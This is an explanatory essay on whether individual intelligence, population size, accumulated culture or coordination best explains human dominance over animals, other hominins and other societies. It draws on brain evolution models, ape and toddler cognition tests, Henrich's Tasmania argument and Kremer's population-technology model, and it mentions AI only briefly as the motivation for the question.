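# Intelligence, numbers and coordination as explanations of historical dominance, and what they imply for AI

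## What is being compared, and why the causes are hard to separate

Dominance is one group's lasting ability to decide what happens to another group, its land or its resources. Humans have it over nearly all other large animals. Modern humans also replaced the Neanderthals and the other kinds of human. In the past few thousand years, some societies have conquered others, sometimes ones with far larger populations, as the Spanish did in the Americas. Historians, biologists and economists have long argued over the causes of these outcomes. The candidates are individual intelligence, numbers, knowledge built up over generations, the ability to organise, and tools or weapons that only one side had.

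Some writers now use the same history to support their worries about AI. Some worry about AI systems that outnumber people, and others about systems that are few but smarter.

The most familiar explanation of human dominance is that humans have bigger brains and more computing power than other animals, and so can work out how to live almost anywhere. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) disagree with this view in *The cultural niche* and argue that people can do so because they learn from one another. Other researchers mainly credit cooperation between strangers, or population size. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people use the same words while comparing different pairs of groups, and because they assume that credit for an outcome can be divided among its causes.

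### What the words mean

Dominance requires neither malice nor a contest. A farmer who drains a pond to plant maize decides what happens to the frogs in it, and may never have noticed them. Total weight doesn't measure dominance very well, because a species can multiply enormously without dominating anyone. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025), in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and livestock have since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, puts the wild total at about 60 million. That change is a fair sign of who decides how land is used, but the larger figure includes cattle and pigs, which make no such decisions.

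A cognitive advantage is a difference in what individuals can learn, infer and plan, given the same upbringing and knowledge. For example, if two sisters take chess lessons from the same teacher and one regularly sees three moves further ahead, she has a cognitive advantage. Upbringing and knowledge have to be the same because a schoolchild today can solve equations that would have stumped a Roman engineer without being any cleverer. Numbers are the count of individuals on each side. Six neighbours can push a car out of mud when one cannot.

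Accumulated knowledge means skills and tools that people have built up over generations and that no individual could have invented alone. Nobody starting from nothing could turn iron ore and rubber sap into a working bicycle in one lifetime. Researchers call this buildup cumulative culture, and *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes its "ratchet effect", in which each innovation builds on earlier ones.

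Coordination is the ability of many people, including strangers, to act on one plan. Builders who have just met, for example, can put up a house from one set of drawings. Institutions are lasting rules and organisations, such as taxes, armies and trading companies, that let people coordinate repeatedly, even after the original participants have gone.

Technology transfer is the spread of tools, weapons or methods from a group that has them to one that lacks them. A village with no factories can still be full of mobile phones. According to the economist Kremer (1993) in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology from other countries, and did not need to invent much of it.

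### Three comparisons

Humans have language, larger brains for their size, more elaborate tools and wider cooperation than other animals, and it is hard to find a case where only one of these varies. Some of the differences are also matters of degree. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* recounts how a young Japanese macaque named Imo began washing sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade other macaques were washing theirs in seawater between bites, perhaps for the flavour. So other animals have traditions, and those traditions change. Of the possible explanations, only numbers look weak from the start, at least as a head count. In the population series Kremer compiled, only about 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, when humans had already spread across most of the world's land.

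The next comparison is between modern humans and other hominins. The Australian Museum defines hominins as modern humans, extinct human species and all our immediate ancestors. The differences here are smaller, and researchers have to infer both ability and numbers from bones, stone tools and DNA. They disagree about whether the minds of these groups differed much.

Both sides in a human conquest belong to the same young species. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) reports that when researchers group people by geographic origin, the genetic differences between groups are substantially smaller than those within them. Two societies at war therefore draw on much the same range of inborn ability but may have very different ships, weapons, writing and tax systems, so conquests test knowledge and organisation far more than inborn ability.

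| Cause | Humans and other animals | Modern humans and other hominins | Human societies with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inborn ability | Differs greatly | Disputed | Hardly differs |
| Numbers | Humans few until farming | Known only by inference | Differ widely, and the smaller side sometimes wins |
| Accumulated knowledge | Differs greatly | Differs, by a disputed amount | Differs greatly |
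| Coordination and institutions | Differ greatly | Mostly unknown | Differ greatly |
| Technology transfer | Close to none | Possible, since the groups met and interbred | Common |

The last column does not prove that intelligence is unimportant. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974) explains that a gene may account for very little of the variation in a population either because it has little effect or because it has a large effect but everyone carries the same version. Statistics on the variation cannot distinguish between the two. Similarly, even a thousand conquests between equally intelligent peoples would not show what happens when one side is much more intelligent.

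### Dividing the credit

Suppose that a group's power is the product of its members' ability, their numbers and how well they coordinate. If one side has 2 times the ability, 3 times the numbers and 4 times the coordination of its rival, it has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 times the power. Because the three factors multiply, it is hard to say how much of that lead came from ability.

Logarithms offer one way to divide the lead among the three factors, because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 2, 3 and 4 are 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39, and they add up to 3.18, the logarithm of 24. Dividing each by the total gives ability about 22%, numbers about 35% and coordination about 44% (rounding pushes the sum past 100). This is a sensible convention for a pure product, but the shares depend on the formula. If power grew with the square of numbers, as some models of battle assume, the same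 two groups would have a lead of 2 × 9 × 4 = 72, and the shares would be roughly 16%, 51% and 32%.

A different approach is to take away one advantage and see how far the lead falls. The philosopher Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause as the effect with the cause present minus the effect with the cause at some baseline level, with everything else held constant. Without its advantage in ability, the stronger side has 12 times its rival's power instead of 24, a loss of half. Without its advantage in numbers it has 8 times, a loss of two thirds, and without its advantage in coordination it has 6 times, a loss of three quarters. These losses add up to about 192%. Northcott accepts this because several causes can each be responsible for most of one effect.

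Credit for a victory also depends on how much power winning takes. If winning takes 20 times the rival's power, the stronger side needs all three of its advantages, and none deserves more credit than another. If it takes only 10 times, the stronger side could have won without its edge in ability but not without either of the others. Northcott makes a similar point about Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. On that assumption, each army made the whole difference between winning and not winning, and this would still be true if the British had brought ten times as many men as the Prussians.

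How much intelligence explains also depends on the baseline. If we compare actual humans with imaginary humans who have the minds of chimpanzees, intelligence explains nearly everything people have ever done, but if the imaginary humans are only very slightly less intelligent than real ones, it may explain almost nothing. Two scholars who assume different baselines without stating them can therefore reach opposite conclusions about intelligence and both be right.

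The lead cannot be divided into shares when one factor is a threshold that a group must pass first. Suppose a group cannot coordinate at all without language. Without language, its coordination and power are then zero, whatever its ability and numbers, and zero has no logarithm. Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions can be compared by counting the bricks each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volumes of mortar and brick. Northcott's subtraction still works in such a case, but it credits the entire lead to language and also to each other factor the group could not do without.

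Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, add that the strength of a partial cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Skill at planning large hunts, for example, helps a species a great deal if its members can talk, but little otherwise. This is a reason to distrust any estimate of a cause's share that was made for one comparison and then applied to another.

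### Causes that feed one another

In history, intelligence, numbers and coordination also change each other. For example, better tools let a society feed more people, who then make better tools.

Kremer built a model from these two halves. In the first, population rises until the available technology can feed no more people at the usual standard of living. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer calls a generous estimate, doubling the level of technology eventually supports eight times as many people. In the second half, each person has the same small chance of inventing something and everybody can use each invention, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Together, the halves imply that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which makes growth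 much faster than exponential.

That roughly matches the record for most of history. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Growth reached about 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed. The early figures are rough guesses, but the overall acceleration is too large to be a measurement error.

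Each half has separate support. The economists Ashraf and Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards, as the first half implies. In support of the second half, the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports laboratory studies in which larger or partly connected groups were more likely to build up knowledge. Those experiments involve tasks like folding paper aeroplanes, so they show little more than that the idea is plausible.

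A loop like this makes it hard to separate the effects of numbers and technology. If a society in 1500 had both more people and better tools than its neighbour, many of those people were alive because of earlier tools, and many of the tools existed because of earlier people. Inborn ability may also be part of the loop. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, argue that dependence on cultural traditions reshaped the human life course and lengthened childhood, when people do much of their learning.

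The candidate causes tend to occur together. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) coded 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years on nine characteristics, including population, territory, government, writing and money. Every characteristic correlated with every other, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and a single combined scale captured about 77% of the variation. Historians will therefore struggle to find many large societies without government to compare with many small ones that had plenty of it.

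The order in which changes happened can help a little in separating the causes. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) used the same database to follow societies through time. On average, societies grew first in population and territory, then improved their writing, record-keeping and money, and then grew in size again. Shin and colleagues suggest that societies reach a size beyond which they can barely grow until they handle information better. If so, which cause matters more depends on the stage a society has reached. But the pattern is an average, and the societies of the Americas in the sample mostly did not follow it.

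A better way to break the loop is to find a case where something outside it set one of the causes. Kremer used the end of the last ice age, when rising seas flooded the land bridges around 10,000 BC and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This left four regions with very different land areas and, presumably, very different starting populations. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas. If size had no bearing on invention, the chance of that order would have been 1 in 24. This is evidence that numbers drive technology, but it rests on four regions whose land differed in quality, and Kremer's model fits some of them badly. With its parameters set to match the Old World, the model predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas in 1500. The estimate Kremer used was 0.36, which is at the low end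 of the range of estimates.

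## The view that individual intelligence made humans dominant

In Kremer's model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something, so larger populations invent more. Chimpanzees also live in groups and use tools, but probably no number of them would invent a kiln. People who attribute human dominance to intelligence start from that difference, and argue that human minds can do something other animals' minds cannot. In their view, numbers, tools and organisation matter mainly because such minds can use them.

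### The cognitive niche

John Tooby and Irven DeVore gave the view its best-known form in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker developed it in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). They start from the observation that, apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey therefore evolve speed, armour and stealth, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them evolve sharper teeth or better livers in turn, and each side keeps adapting to the other over many generations.

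Tooby and DeVore argued that every ecosystem has an opening, which they called the cognitive niche, for a species that gets past other organisms' defences by reasoning about cause and effect and by acting together. Grazing animals can eat a poisonous root only after evolving a way to break the poison down, but a person who works out that soaking removes the poison can eat the root that week. The plant can respond only by evolving, which is far too slow. Pinker thinks this gave humans a tremendous advantage over everything they ate, and notes that prehistoric people probably wiped out many large animals soon after reaching new lands.

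His main illustration is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon watched among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They lit material from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After they had dug several holes without reaching the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened at the surface for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to measure the distance, and the next hole they dug was in the right place.

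Nothing in an armadillo's evolution prepared it for hunters who could reason this way. But Pinker himself says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning from earlier generations and improvised the rest, so the hunt doesn't show how much one clever person could have managed alone. He also cites evidence that among hunter-gatherers, men produce fewer calories than they eat until they are about 18, and their output peaks at 32. Hunting clearly takes years to learn, but these figures don't show how much men learn from practice and how much from other hunters.

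Pinker gives reasoning, language and cooperation between unrelated people equal places in the cognitive niche, because each makes the others more valuable. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill, whereas someone who gives away a fish loses it. Language makes knowledge easy to share, which gives people a reason to cooperate, and cooperation gives them a reason to talk. On his account, human ancestors entered the niche because they already had hands free for making things, ate some meat and lived in groups. His version of the view is therefore about intelligence in a social animal, and it overlaps with its rivals more than one might expect from its name.

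### What a costly brain implies

The biological case rests on the brain's growth and the demands it places on the body. Brains tripled in size over about four million years, from the australopiths, early upright relatives of humans with brains little bigger than a chimpanzee's, to modern humans. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls and found that relative brain size rose gradually within species, and faster in the later ones, with no sign of a jump whenever a new species split off. We would expect this acceleration if brains and something else, such as language or technology, kept making each other more valuable, although the skulls can't show what else was involved.

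Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability. An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) that it also has about three times as many neurons, 257 billion. But 251 billion of those are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, which leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex alone, the outer layer that is heavily involved in reasoning and planning, has about 16 billion by the usual estimate.

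Human counts are less certain than that figure suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the number of neurons in the whole brain, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the standard figure. For the cortex, the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies. Even the lowest is well above the elephant's count outside the cerebellum, so the comparison holds whichever of the three is right.

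All these neurons need energy. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that glucose use per neuron varies by only about 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. A brain with three times as many neurons therefore uses roughly three times the energy. According to *From fossils to mind*, the adult human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its daily energy, and at one stage of childhood it uses more than 60% of the body's energy at rest.

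As a rough calculation, suppose a person needs 100 units of energy a day, including 20 for the brain. With a third as many neurons, the brain would need about 7 units, and the person about 87 in total. The larger brain therefore raises daily food needs by around 15% for life. It also makes birth more dangerous. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that a child's brain uses energy that could have gone into growth, so human bodies stay smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer than they otherwise would.

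If large brains had brought no benefit, people with slightly smaller ones would have needed less food, survived lean years more often and left more children, and brains would have shrunk. Brains grew instead, so their benefits presumably outweighed the need for extra food. This is a good argument that large brains helped people reproduce, but it doesn't show that they made humans dominant. If people had used their intelligence mainly to outwit one another, brains could have grown for millions of years without giving the species any more power over lions or rivers.

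### Which pressures would produce a human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to find out why humans evolved large brains. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for correlations, such as between brain size and group size in different primates. They could not tell from these correlations alone whether large groups favoured large brains or large brains made large groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner instead built a mathematical model of a growing body and let it evolve.

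The model follows females, whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age, a female divides her spare energy among these three parts, which use it to grow. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and she uses the skills to get more energy. She may face nature alone or with a partner of the same age, compete against one other individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner took their figures for how much energy each tissue uses largely from measurements. They then tried the possible mixtures of these four challenges and looked for the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

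| Type of challenge | Share in the mixture that best fits modern humans |
|---|---|
| One individual against nature | About 60% |
| Two partners against nature | About 30% |
| Two partners against two others | About 10% |
| One individual against another | About 0% |

These percentages describe how often individuals in the model met each kind of challenge, not how much each kind contributed to the size of the human brain. Cooperation makes up 30% of the best mixture, but adding more of it made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of learning their own. Competition between individuals produced either brains that were too large and bodies that were too small, or a collapse in which growing a brain no longer brought any benefit. Only the challenges of facing nature alone increased brains to human size. That fits the cognitive niche well and counts against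 the idea that people became clever mainly by scheming against each other.

The model produced human-sized brains only when the benefits of further learning fell off slowly as individuals became more skilled. In most versions of the model, a skilled individual soon gains little from learning more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could slow this decline, since someone surrounded by skilled people always has something useful left to learn. They did not model culture, but their result suggests that accumulated knowledge may have helped produce the brains that the intelligence view starts from.

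The model fits well partly because some of its parameters were chosen to make it fit. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, count 26 parameters. They took 12 from data, but five were set by hand so that growth in the model roughly matched real growth, and the three that fix the mixture of challenges were chosen to match adult brains and bodies. The model matches fossils over time less well. The brain mass of its *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 grams before settling. The model also limits cooperation to two individuals of the same age, which leaves out most of what people do together.

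González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, later reran the model with new mathematics and found no direct selection for brain size. Fertility in the model depends only on the number of mature egg follicles, and survival does not depend on the brain. Brains grew because mutations that enlarged them also tended to increase the follicle count when conditions were hard and learning continued to bring benefits. Towards the end of the simulated history, slightly smaller brains would have raised fitness, but they did not evolve. The absence of direct selection follows partly from the model's assumptions, since intelligence helps individuals obtain energy but not escape predators. The result still shows that an energy-intensive organ can outgrow its most useful size, so energy use alone does not establish how much benefit a large brain brings.

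### The argument from speed

Supporters of the intelligence view can also argue that human intelligence required little biological change. By most measures, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* estimates that it has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes its size mainly to fast growth that continues from the womb into early infancy, which evolution achieved by adjusting a few gene regulators. Yet gorillas live in a few African forests, while humans, as Boyd and colleagues recount, had settled almost every habitat on land by 5,000 years ago. If a modest genetic change came before such a large change in power, a small improvement in minds may have large effects. Some writers on AI find this the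 most worrying lesson of human history.

The weak point is the word "modest", because a small genetic change can make a large difference to a mind. Libé-Philippot (2025), in *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, describes two extra copies of a gene called SRGAP2 that arose as the genus *Homo* emerged. In mice, neurons in which these copies were highly active matured more slowly and formed more connections, and the animals learned better. Human neurons take about five to ten years to form their connections, compared with months in macaques. The number of changed genes is therefore a poor measure of how far human minds moved from those of other apes, and having three times the neurons is not obviously a small step either.

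Timing is also a problem for this view, because large brains evolved long before humans became dominant. *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived before modern humans, had reached its typical large brain size by about 600,000 years ago, and later Neanderthals had brains at least as large as people have now. Modern humans only settled permanently outside Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago, and farming is more recent still. On Kremer's figures for the period before 10,000 BC, the population would have taken more than 95,000 years to double, while at the rate of the 1960s it took about 35 years. Brains did not grow between those periods, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that they have shrunk somewhat in the past 10,000 years.

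Bigger brains therefore cannot explain the acceleration, and defenders of the intelligence view have to explain the delay. One reply is that skulls show brain size but little about wiring, so minds may have improved after brains stopped growing. That is possible, but would be more convincing with independent evidence of when the improvement came. A better reply is that self-reinforcing growth, as in Kremer's model, starts slowly and can speed up without any change in individual intelligence.

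Pinker has another explanation for why science arrived late. He argues that abstract reasoning does not come naturally to people, who do it by reusing mental tools that evolved for objects, places and forces. For example, a chemist learns to picture a substance as tiny parts joined together. Few people invent such ideas, though everyone can learn them. This accounts for the delay, but it also implies that modern power depends on teaching.

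The delay also looks shorter when dominance means power over other animals rather than fast technological progress. If prehistoric hunters drove many large species to extinction, humans had that power long before farming began.

### *Homo naledi*

*Homo naledi*, which researchers discovered in South Africa's Rising Star cave in 2013, is a difficult case for anyone who ranks minds by brain size. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives its brain volume as 465 to 610 millilitres, less than half that of people today and similar to an australopith's. But its bones are only 241,000 to 335,000 years old, so it lived when other human species had much larger brains.

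Fuentes, Kissel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* that *Homo naledi* carried its dead into a cave. The bodies lay more than 30 metres below the surface, beyond more than 80 metres of difficult passages. Fuentes and colleagues say that the bones are too widely spread to have fallen in at one point, and that the sediment rules out water or mud having carried them. They think the group put some bodies in shallow holes and covered them before they decayed. They reason that doing all this in the dark required planning, communication and probably fire.

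Other researchers dispute this. Cofran and colleagues acknowledge that the claim of deliberate burial is controversial, and cite Martinón-Torres and colleagues, Pettitt and Val in that debate. If the claim is correct, the burial would be the earliest on record. Much of the case comes from people involved in the discovery, including John Hawks, who is an author of both papers, and Lee Berger, who led the project. Some of the claims also require more inference than others. The bones were observed deep in the cave, but the claim that bodies were carried there depends on ruling out every natural route. The claim that graves were dug requires a further inference, and the claim of a shared sense of meaning requires still more. Fuentes and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the later disturbance of some bones was commemorative or accidental.

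If *Homo naledi* buried its dead, then a species with a small brain could plan and coordinate in ways no living ape does, and total brain size is a worse measure of intelligence than many people assumed. Cofran and colleagues describe parts of its frontal lobe as similar in shape to a modern human's, so the organisation of a brain may matter as much as its volume. This does not refute the claim that intelligence brings dominance, because *Homo naledi* was not dominant, as far as anyone knows. Even if the burial claim is wrong, the species shows that small-brained humans could survive alongside large-brained ones for a long time.

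### Necessary, but perhaps not sufficient

Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees at planning, reasoning about causes and working out what others are thinking, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. A defender of the intelligence view can agree with both points, because intelligence could have been necessary even if people also needed hands, language and company to achieve much with it. Octopuses, by comparison, have eight dexterous arms and are highly intelligent according to Pinker, but they mostly live alone, die young and pass on little of what they learn.

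The defender can also argue that learning from others, which Boyd and colleagues emphasise, is itself a mental ability. A learner has to notice who is worth copying, then follow and remember a long sequence of steps. A species that is better at this therefore has a cognitive advantage. On this reading, the two camps agree that human minds are special but disagree about which ability made humans dominant. Experiments comparing toddlers with apes can partly answer that question.

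Researchers still disagree about whether intelligence or culture came first. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that abilities such as sophisticated collective problem-solving evolved because foragers already depended on passing knowledge on, and those who did it better left more descendants. Advanced intelligence would then be largely a result of culture. In Pinker's account, know-how, language and cooperation grew together from small beginnings, with no single first cause. It is hard to distinguish the two accounts using fossils, because both predict that brain size increased gradually and then faster.

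They differ more clearly over whether people understand the tools they use. If the cognitive niche explains human success, people should usually have some idea of why their methods work, because they or their neighbours reasoned them out. Boyd and colleagues think people often don't, and survive by faithfully copying methods that nobody in the group could have designed.

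## The view that accumulated knowledge made humans dominant

Some European explorers had to survive without such inherited methods. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island the following year, and all 129 men eventually died. Inuit families had lived in the same region for centuries, hunting seals through the ice and sewing clothes warm enough for the winter. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, and they had more than a year to work out how to live there. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, one of Boyd's co-authors, argues from cases like this that people survive mainly on accumulated knowledge and much less on individual cleverness.

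Franklin's expedition illustrates Henrich's view well but is an imperfect test of it. Over a hundred men arrived together in a place that normally fed small, scattered groups, and illness may have weakened them. Historians also write more about expeditions that ended in disaster than about castaways who coped. Finally, the case compares humans only with other humans. Henrich's view explains why people dominate other animals only if humans are also unusually good at learning from one another.

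### Toddlers and apes

If humans are specially adapted to learn from others, small children should outdo apes at this before they outdo them at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and the orangutans in an Indonesian care centre, and all the apes had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten tested reasoning about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved, and six tested social skills, such as solving a problem after watching someone else solve it.

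| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical world** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Other individuals** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Working out what others see or intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

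The children led only in the social half of the table, as Henrich's view predicts. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led in the physical half too. Physical scores were equal overall but differed on individual tasks. About 74% of the chimpanzees fetched a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children, while the children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the human speciality may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

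The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task, in which each participant had only three trials at learning a demonstrated solution. Without that task, the children's average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%, which narrows the gap from 38 percentage points to 20. Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, whereas the children's brains still had most of their development ahead. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this later lead mostly to what children learn from the people around them, but a test at a single age can't separate the effect of that learning from the effect of brain development.

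Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Yet dogs have built up no technology, so social skill alone is not enough to produce it.

### Why keeping a skill can take hundreds of people

Even good learners usually lose something when they copy an expert. If every generation lost a little, skills would fade. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) built a model to find out when a population can avoid this.

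Suppose N people learn to make fishing nets by copying the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the person they copied because they misremember a step or miss a detail, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. The next generation copies whoever is now the best. Average skill rises if the best learners surpass the person they copied by enough to make up for what the typical learner loses.

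Henrich used two quantities to describe the learners. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the model's skill, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy. The second, β, is how widely the learners' results spread. He assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually high values. The change in average skill over one generation then has two parts:

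1. The best of N people is expected to be β × ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. If everyone could copy the best person perfectly, average skill would rise by this much.
2. Copying is imperfect, so learners end up on average at −α + 0.577β relative to that person. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result.

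Adding the two parts gives:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill stays level at a critical number of learners, N* = exp(α/β − 0.577). It improves with more learners and declines with fewer.

If α is 7 and β is 1, the critical number is exp(6.423), or about 616 people. With 300 learners, skill would fall by about 0.7 each generation, and with 1,232 it would rise by about 0.7. If β were 40% higher, α/β would be 5 instead of 7, and the critical number would be about 83.

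Raising β helps a lot, but β measures only how much people's results differ when they try to copy the same thing, not how intelligent they are. Careless students who all make different mistakes have a large β, while excellent students who reproduce their teacher's work exactly have a β of zero and never improve on it. Intelligence would more obviously reduce α, because clever learners lose less when they copy. It could also lower β by making everyone accurate, or raise it if clever people try more experiments. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the critical number would not change. Both quantities also depend on the skill, since some techniques leave more room for lucky variations than others.

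Henrich stresses numbers, but differences between minds can also matter a great deal in his formula. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the critical number by about 2.7. If chimpanzees found a skill so hard to copy that α/β was 20, they would need about 270 million learners in contact with one another to keep it. Nobody has measured this ratio for chimpanzees, but the example shows that a moderate difference in learning ability could determine whether a species accumulates knowledge at all.

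Additional people also help less and less in Henrich's model. Each doubling of the population adds the same fixed amount to the change in skill, whereas in Kremer's model technology grows at a rate proportional to the population. If a skill's difficulty is measured by α/β, a thousand learners can maintain skills of difficulty up to about 7.5, and a million can maintain skills about twice as hard, up to about 14.4.

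### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, long before rising seas cut them off at the end of the ice age. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. By Henrich's account, Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. Mainland groups in the south wore warm possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians hung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease on their skin.

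Tasmanians had once made at least some of the missing tools. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island around the same time, although fish remained plentiful.

Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He halved it because men and women learned different skills, then left out children and older people, which gave about 800 learners. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians had belonged to a much larger network. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000 and β was 1, a skill with an α of 6 would keep improving, though at about half the earlier rate. A skill with an α of 8 would go from improving by about 0.9 each generation to declining by about 0.5. The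 model therefore predicts that an isolated population will lose its hardest skills while its simpler ones survive or improve. Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the same period.

Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians had little use for the things they gave up. One suggested that grease protects people from the cold better than clothing, and others that seals and seabirds were better food than fish. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in an even colder maritime climate and ate similar animals. They had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets, sewn canoes and moccasins. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland,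 and they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples. These comparisons make it hard to explain the whole pattern by climate alone.

The larger problem is that Tasmanian technology may not have declined overall. Henrich's list of losses includes tools that Tasmanians may never have had, and it is uncertain even that they once fished, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which concluded that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes after their isolation. If that is right, the record is close to the opposite of what the model predicts. The loss of bone tools seems well established, but a general loss of complex skills does not. Nobody has measured α or β for these tools,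 so it is easy to decide after the fact that whatever disappeared must have been hard to learn.

In any case, people with two dozen kinds of tool lived on the island for thousands of years and hunted its seals and wallabies. Dominance over other animals may therefore take much less accumulated knowledge than most societies have.

### Comparing many societies

One island is too little evidence to show how much population size matters, so researchers have compared toolkits across many peoples. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef had one, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever had 16. In this small sample, societies with more people had more kinds of tool, and their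 tools had more parts on average. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact with outsiders, so an island's population is fairly close to the number of people who can learn from one another.

A larger comparison, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 small-scale societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many tools they had and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. The risk of food running out did not explain the pattern.

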